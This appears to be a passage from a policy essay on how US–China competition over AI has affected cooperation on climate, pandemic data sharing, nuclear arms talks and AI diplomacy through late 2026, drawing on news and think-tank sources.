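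AI's demand for electricity could speed this up by creating more customers for solar panels and batteries. Climate Power says China has made clean energy growth central to its AI strategy. But China is still building coal plants too, so the AI race does not push a country towards any one fuel.

Competition has limits as a climate policy. In 2024 the United States put a 100% tariff on Chinese electric cars, which protects American carmakers but keeps cheap models from American drivers. Governments that want their own factories may choose more expensive solar panels over Chinese ones. Cheap panels also do little about methane from cattle or CO₂ from cement, where cutting emissions still costs a country more than it gains. For those emissions, countries still need joint bodies like the Sunnylands working group.

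### Science agreements and biological data

The effects of technological rivalry are clearer in health research. The United States and China signed a science and technology agreement in 1979, and scientists from both countries have since worked together on influenza and other diseases. In the 1990s, a joint study of almost 250,000 Chinese women confirmed that folic acid supplements prevent serious birth defects.

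The two governments used to renew the US–China Science and Technology Agreement about every five years. In 2023 and early 2024 they extended it for only six months at a time, while American critics argued that it helped China's armed forces and technology companies. The agreement lapsed in August 2024. The December 2024 renewal covers only basic research and excludes critical and emerging technologies, including AI. It also has stronger rules on sharing data and protecting researchers.

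Competition over technology therefore narrowed the agreement but did not end it. Much research on infectious diseases counts as basic research, so the two countries can still do it together. The new limit could cause problems as biologists use more AI. A joint project to sequence bat viruses would probably qualify, but a project to train a model that predicts which of those viruses could infect people might not.

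Limits on data sharing are more directly connected to AI. In February 2024 Biden ordered restrictions on transferring Americans' sensitive data in bulk to China and several other countries. One reason he gave was that those countries could use the data to develop AI. Under the resulting rule, which took effect in April 2025, American companies generally may not give Chinese buyers genomic data on more than 100 Americans. That month the US National Institutes of Health also barred institutions in China from its controlled databases, which hold genetic and health information about research volunteers.

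The two countries can still share information about an outbreak under these limits. The bulk-data rule exempts pathogen data found in human samples, and anyone can download virus sequences from GenBank. But the limits make it harder for Chinese and American scientists to jointly study why an infection kills some people and barely affects others, because that work needs human genomes.

Besides AI, American officials had other reasons for the restrictions, including worries about espionage, blackmail and the privacy of the volunteers. China had imposed its own limits in 2019, when it barred foreign organisations from collecting Chinese genetic material on their own and tightened the rules for sending it abroad. Both governments would probably restrict genomic data even without AI, but AI makes large collections more valuable, which gives each government more reason to hold on to them.

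### COVID-19 and the American exit from WHO

The worst breakdown in health cooperation began before the chip controls. In the three years to early 2020, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention cut its staff in China from about 47 to about 14. After COVID-19 appeared in Wuhan, each government accused the other of mishandling or causing the pandemic.

An international team that WHO sent to Wuhan in early 2021 did not get all the raw data it wanted on the first COVID-19 patients. That July China rejected WHO's plan for a second phase, which included audits of laboratories in the city. In June 2025 WHO's expert group on the origins of diseases found that most of the available evidence pointed to a virus that spread from animals, but could not rule out a laboratory accident. China had still not provided hundreds of virus sequences from early patients or the information the group had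 requested about laboratory work in Wuhan.

More powerful AI would be of limited use in tracing the virus's origin because the missing evidence is in Chinese records. A model might detect signs of engineering in a genome, but it could not establish whether a researcher caught a natural virus in a laboratory or a trader caught it from an animal at a market. China's silence is also consistent with the incentives any government has to withhold information about a damaging outbreak, whatever its views on chips.

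Trump first gave notice that the United States would leave WHO in July 2020, and Biden withdrew the notice in January 2021. Trump gave notice again in January 2025, and the exit took effect a year later. He accused WHO of mishandling the pandemic and yielding to political influence, and complained that China paid far less than the United States despite having about four times as many people. He did not cite AI, and his first attempt to leave came more than two years before the US chip export controls.

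The US withdrawal from WHO makes poor relations with China more damaging to pandemic cooperation. While both countries were members, their scientists could meet in WHO committees even when their governments were barely speaking. Cooperation now depends more on direct contacts, which either government can cut off during a dispute over Taiwan or trade.

### Nuclear talks and arms for Taiwan

American and Chinese officials met in Washington on 6 November 2023 for their first formal talks on nuclear arms control in almost five years, according to The Spokesman-Review's *China suspends nuclear talks with the U.S. over Taiwan arms sales*. That gap therefore began well before the chip controls.

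The two sides left the talks without a joint statement. The Americans had hoped to learn more about China's nuclear plans, but a senior official complained that they learned nothing new. On 17 July 2024, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian announced that China would hold off on another round of talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

Washington had continued selling arms to Taiwan. *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024) lists four packages, worth just over $1 billion in total, that the United States approved between the November meeting and Lin's announcement. They included $360 million of drones and loitering munitions, which circle over an area before striking. In April, Congress also provided $2 billion to help Taiwan buy weapons.

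Taiwan does not fully explain the change, because the United States was already arming it before the talks. In August 2023 the Biden administration notified Congress that it would use a military aid programme normally reserved for sovereign states to help Taiwan pay for weapons, and China still came to the talks three months later. Either Beijing found the later sales less acceptable, or it had other reasons to stop the talks.

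Kulacki (2024), in *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here's Why*, argues that China had other reasons for suspending the talks. Lin also mentioned unspecified American actions that undermined mutual trust. Kulacki thinks these included tariffs, military activity near China and restrictions on China's access to critical technologies. Chinese officials had wanted Washington to give up the idea of "strategic competition" and apparently saw no sign in November that it would. An informal meeting in Shanghai four months later also went badly, and Kulacki thinks it highly likely that Chinese experts' gloomy accounts of it influenced their leaders.

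This is the best evidence that the technology dispute affected nuclear talks. But Kulacki had to infer what Lin meant, and technology is only one item on a long list. China also attended the November 2023 talks less than three weeks after the October chip controls. In May 2024, two months before it put the nuclear talks on hold, it sent officials to Geneva to discuss AI risks with the Americans.

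China has another reason to refuse the talks, one it was already giving before the chip controls. Beijing argues that it is not comparable to Russia and the United States because its arsenal is much smaller, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). American negotiators wanted China to reveal more about its forces, and a country with a smaller arsenal may lose more by doing so. A promise to stop selling weapons to Taiwan would have removed Beijing's stated objection to the talks, but it would not have addressed this concern about the size of its arsenal.

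China uses its willingness to talk as leverage because it loses little by suspending a meeting and can easily reverse the decision. The US State Department complained in 2024 that linking nuclear talks to arms sales "undermines strategic stability". Some contact continued. According to Arms Control Today, officials met quietly in 2026 to discuss the American allegation that China had resumed nuclear testing. That November, Xi joined Trump and Putin in promising a dialogue on nuclear risks.

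### Meetings recover faster than laws

Rivalry over AI has had little visible effect on whether American and Chinese officials meet to discuss climate, health or nuclear risk. China broke off climate and nuclear talks mainly over Taiwan. The United States left the Paris Agreement and WHO, and is due to leave the UN climate convention in 2027, because Trump objected to them. AI has had more effect on decisions that one government can make alone, such as keeping a coal plant open or closing a database to foreign scientists.

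These unilateral measures may last longer than a suspended dialogue. Biden and Xi revived climate talks in a single evening in Bali, but a power company that has paid to extend a coal plant's life will want to run it for years. An American president who reopened genomic databases to China would risk looking careless about national security. A count of summits and joint statements could therefore miss much of the harm that AI rivalry does.

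The evidence cannot fully separate AI's effect on cooperation from the effect of the wider US–China rivalry. The United States restricted chip exports to China partly because it feared China's military, in large part because of a possible war over Taiwan. The same fear makes nuclear talks harder, so the chip controls and the failure of talks may have a common cause. Cooperation has also broken down too few times for a statistical test.

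The record suggests that easing the chip dispute would not be enough to restore cooperation. Trump eased it in December 2025 by letting China buy better chips, but a month later he ordered the United States to leave the UN climate convention. China would still object to American weapons in Taiwan and to limits on a nuclear arsenal much smaller than its rivals'.

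## The record of diplomacy about AI and its effect on other risks

Governments have also begun to negotiate about AI itself. These talks could help cooperation on pandemics, climate change and nuclear weapons if rivals gain contacts, trust and ways of checking compliance that they can use on those issues too. The talks could also hurt that cooperation by diverting leaders' attention, diplomats, money and bargaining power from it.

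### How linking issues can help or harm

Issue linkage can make a combined deal possible when two separate deals would fail. Suppose more openness about nuclear weapons would benefit the United States by 4 points and hurt China by 1, while looser chip controls would benefit China by 3 and hurt the United States by 1. Each government would reject the deal that hurts it. Combining the deals would give the United States a net gain of 3 and China a net gain of 2, so both should accept.

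Linkage can also block a deal that would benefit both sides. Suppose an agreement on AI accidents is worth 2 to each side, but China will sign only if the United States stops selling weapons to Taiwan, which Washington counts as a loss of 5. The package would leave the United States 3 worse off, so it refuses, and neither side gains the 2. China might still make the demand in the hope that Washington gives in.

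The United States eased controls on some AI chips while China suspended export controls on rare earths and other critical minerals until November, according to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum on the leaders' May 2026 summit. Washington cannot offer the same concession again in a nuclear or climate deal without first withdrawing it. However, there is no sign that Washington would otherwise have eased the chip controls in return for nuclear openness.

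### One sentence about nuclear weapons

When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Dawn reported that China's official summary included the same point. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said in a briefing that this was the first such statement by the two countries and an example of how they could manage risk while competing (transcript, American Presidency Project).

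GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* reports that China resisted a public declaration on keeping AI from controlling nuclear weapons until Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024. An agreement had looked easy a year earlier. Before the two leaders' November 2023 summit, an expert told Breaking Defense that "even the craziest dictator" could probably agree to one, and a Hong Kong newspaper reported that a pledge was close.

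Neither side gave up much, as Sullivan said that neither country was about to hand its nuclear weapons to AI, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). The statement covers only the decision to use the weapons, not the AI warnings and briefings that may shape that decision, and it includes no way to check whether either side is keeping its word.

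AI did, however, give the two governments a way to discuss nuclear weapons when China was refusing formal arms control talks. A rule about who decides to launch applies equally to large and small arsenals, so it avoids China's usual objection to limits. This is the best evidence that diplomacy about AI can help with another danger. The help was limited, since two years later, in their statement with Russia, the leaders were still only promising a dialogue on nuclear risks.

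### From Beijing to Shenzhen

After the May 2026 summit, China's foreign ministry confirmed that Xi and Donald Trump had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also described a planned protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists. Such a protocol could directly reduce the danger of pandemics, because a capable model might help a terrorist design a pathogen.

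In September, after a summit in Washington, the U.S. and Chinese governments put the dialogue in writing and added a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements, which are almost identical except that the White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) announced that the next round would be in November.

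Some people compared the channel to the Cold War hotline, but Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. This matters because a government may not want to report its own accident. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's network, an early warning would help the hospital, but giving it would also mean admitting fault. Governments face a similar choice when they discover an outbreak.

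The September summit may have helped more with nuclear risk through a separate promise. The two sides agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Such contacts could help in any military emergency, whether or not AI caused it. The governments announced this measure and the one on AI together, but that does not mean that the AI talks led to the military agreement. Crisis communications also work only if both sides answer. In February 2023, China declined a call from the US defence secretary after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon.

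Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). China's official account presents human control as Xi's own position rather than a joint commitment. It reports that Trump wanted more cooperation on "super intelligence", farm products and energy, but does not mention military AI.

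American officials described a much bigger result. Sputnik reported that Trump told reporters the next day that he and Xi had agreed to draw up safety rules for AI together. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's claim that the leaders agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes.

Bessent also said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", which is a much weaker rule than requiring a human to take part in every decision. A person could order an attack and still leave the choice of targets to software. But under the stricter rule, a missile-defence system may have to wait for approval when a missile is seconds away. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the arrangement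 would work.

| Date | What the two countries reportedly agreed | Source of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments' written summaries |
| May 2026 | A dialogue on AI | Officials' remarks on both sides |
| September 2026 | The dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Matching written statements |
| November 2026 | Joint safety rules for AI | Trump's remarks to reporters |
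| November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent's television interview |

The broadest promises have the least written support. If China later acts differently, it can reasonably answer that it never published any such commitment.

Competition over chips did not prevent these meetings. Three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls, including on Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad. According to Xinhua, Xi had complained about this kind of policy at the Washington talks in September, saying that the two countries should each use their strengths instead of guarding against each other.

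None of the written commitments on AI includes verification, so they have not yet given nuclear or biological agreements a new way to check compliance. So far, ideas have mostly passed from nuclear verification to AI, through researchers such as Daley and Panda who apply its history. Chatham House argues that China cannot accept rules that would give outsiders access to its confidential models and training processes. If that is right, governments will probably agree to report accidents long before they agree to inspections.

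### Summits and UN bodies

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States and China both signed its declaration, which called for international cooperation on AI risks. Later summits in Seoul, Paris and Delhi gave more room to AI's economic benefits. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) recall in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that US Vice President JD Vance said in Paris he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The United States and Britain did not sign the Paris declaration.

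The Netherlands and South Korea have led separate consultations on military AI, which produced declarations endorsing human control over critical military technologies. GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026) supports such efforts but calls most of them disjointed and reactive.

The UN General Assembly has created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel could give governments a common set of facts, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does on climate. But its mandate is limited to non-military uses, so it cannot examine AI in nuclear command systems. Chatham House warns that the UN lacks the speed and technical capacity to keep up with AI, and that its consensus process tends to weaken texts until everyone can accept them. The same problem has held up the climate talks, and a new forum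 that uses the same process would still have it.

Britain will try to reach an agreement on AI in a smaller group, the G20 forum of large economies, when it holds the presidency in 2027. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced in November 2026 that Andy Burnham would seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The G20 includes the three countries with the largest nuclear arsenals. Independent checks would probably be the hardest part of the plan to achieve, because they go well beyond anything the United States and China have promised each other on AI.

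### Has AI taken attention and money from other dangers?

Summit agendas offer only weak evidence that diplomacy about AI has displaced work on other risks. At Hiroshima in May 2023, the leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, started a process on AI governance and also issued a separate statement on nuclear disarmament. The Bletchley AI summit had around 100 participants, far too few to have drawn many negotiators away from the UN climate summit, which opened four weeks later and attracted more than 80,000 people.

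The G20 agenda has shifted more clearly. South Africa's presidency in 2025 gave priority to climate finance and disaster resilience. The United States, which took over for 2026, chose deregulation, energy supplies and new technologies. Trump opposed climate agreements, so his administration would probably have dropped the subject even without AI. A count of words in official documents might show mentions of AI rising as mentions of climate fell, but that would not be enough to conclude that AI had displaced climate.

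Britain's spending on its AI Safety Institute is small compared with the recent cut to WHO's budget. Chatham House reports that Britain committed £100 million over two years to the institute in 2023. WHO's members cut the organisation's proposed budget for 2026–27 by about $1.1 billion, to $4.2 billion, after the United States decided to leave. Even if all the institute's money had come from global health, which is unlikely, it would have equalled only about a tenth of that cut. Chatham House attributes the weakness of international institutions partly to spending cuts at the UN and the American exits from WHO and climate agreements. Those cuts and exits have causes other than AI.

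Chatham House also says AI is still a peripheral concern for decision-makers. If so, AI cannot have taken much of their attention from other dangers. But this may already be out of date, since AI was prominent at the US–China summits of 2026.

Private funding and careers have shifted too. The MacArthur Foundation, a major American funder of work on nuclear weapons policy, decided in 2021 to end that programme. The later surge of interest in AI cannot explain the decision, which came more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours is a better example of AI displacing other risks. It has long recommended work on pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI, but in 2025 it announced that it would concentrate on the risks of advanced AI. Some people it advises may still work on pandemics, because AI-designed pathogens are one of those risks.

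It is easiest to imagine AI diplomacy displacing work on other risks in small delegations. The UN scheduled its first Global Dialogue on AI for Geneva in July 2026, the same month that pandemic negotiators were considering the African and European designs for sharing pathogen data. If a mission of four diplomats sends one to a meeting on AI, it loses a quarter of its staff for the other talks, while a mission of 100 loses 1%. AI tools can help the remaining three diplomats read the documents, but they cannot attend the talks in the fourth's place.

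Staff lists would help to measure how much AI diplomacy displaces work on other risks, because they could show whether a foreign ministry hired new people for its AI office or moved, say, two of its five climate negotiators there. Researchers would also need to know whether the ministry later replaced those negotiators, and whether their absence changed the negotiations. Individual cases such as 80,000 Hours show that displacement happens, but they are not enough to estimate its total size.

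### Did the 1963 test ban lead to later treaties?

The nuclear agreements of the 1960s seem to support the idea that narrow deals lead to larger ones. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963 and signed a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space that August. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968, and the first limits on long-range missiles in 1972.

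However, the order of events does not prove that the first agreements caused the later ones. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both governments, and that fear could explain much of what followed. China's first nuclear test, in 1964, gave both superpowers another reason to stop more countries from acquiring the bomb.

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty may have made a complete ban less urgent. It ended most of the radioactive fallout that had worried the public, but the superpowers kept testing underground, and the United States carried out most of its nuclear tests after signing. Governments did not agree on a complete ban until 1996, and it is still not in force. A pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons could have a similar effect if it reassures voters while armed forces build AI into their warning systems.

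The hotline between Washington and Moscow is a more encouraging precedent. The two governments created it because messages had travelled too slowly during the Cuban missile crisis, and their leaders used it during the Six-Day War in 1967. Officials could use an AI incident channel during an outbreak or a missile alert, if the people who answer it can reach their leaders quickly.

### Talks as a way to slow a rival

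Dodge and Hochberg think the United States should reject AI arms control altogether. They argue that China wants it because China is behind in the most advanced models and chips, and so gains if everyone else slows down. They say China also expects American courts to enforce a treaty against American companies, while the Communist Party lets Chinese companies ignore it. They recommend that the United States and its allies deny China chips, manufacturing tools and expertise instead.

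They also doubt that anyone could verify such a treaty, since the same model can write a legal brief in the morning and a fraudulent email at noon without any change that an inspector could see. (They disclose that Anthropic's AI model Claude largely wrote the part of their article that contains this argument.)

The first argument is strongest against a limit on how capable AI systems may become. Suppose American systems score 90 on some measure of capability, Chinese systems score 60, and a treaty caps both at 100. The United States can improve by only 10 points, while China can improve by 40 and catch up. If China also cheats, it can overtake the United States.

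The argument is much weaker against the commitments that the two countries have published. A channel for reporting accidents does not slow down American developers. Neither does a rule that only people may decide to use nuclear weapons, which the United States had already adopted for itself. Countries that are behind also do not always want limits. China, for example, is behind in nuclear weapons but has not wanted limits on them.

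*America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* replies that a shared perception of threat may be enough to get rivals to negotiate, and cites past cooperation on the ozone layer, infectious disease and nuclear proliferation. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, worked together to eradicate smallpox while they were enemies. The Soviet Union proposed a worldwide campaign in 1958 and donated huge quantities of vaccine, the United States supplied money and experts, and WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980. But secretly building better AI could give either rival a military advantage, which leaving smallpox in circulation could not.

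GCSP's July article argues that governments usually begin with narrow, practical steps and build larger systems later, as they did in civil aviation and nuclear safety. It finds that American, Chinese and other policymakers share four main worries about AI: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that their operators cannot control. It suggests a standard definition of a serious AI incident and a reporting deadline of about 72 hours.

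Agreements based on these fears would help with some global dangers more than others. The United States and China both lose if a terrorist uses AI to make a pathogen, so they have a common interest in preventing it. Climate change also harms both countries, but they disagree mainly over who should pay to limit it, and a shared fear of AI does not help settle that.
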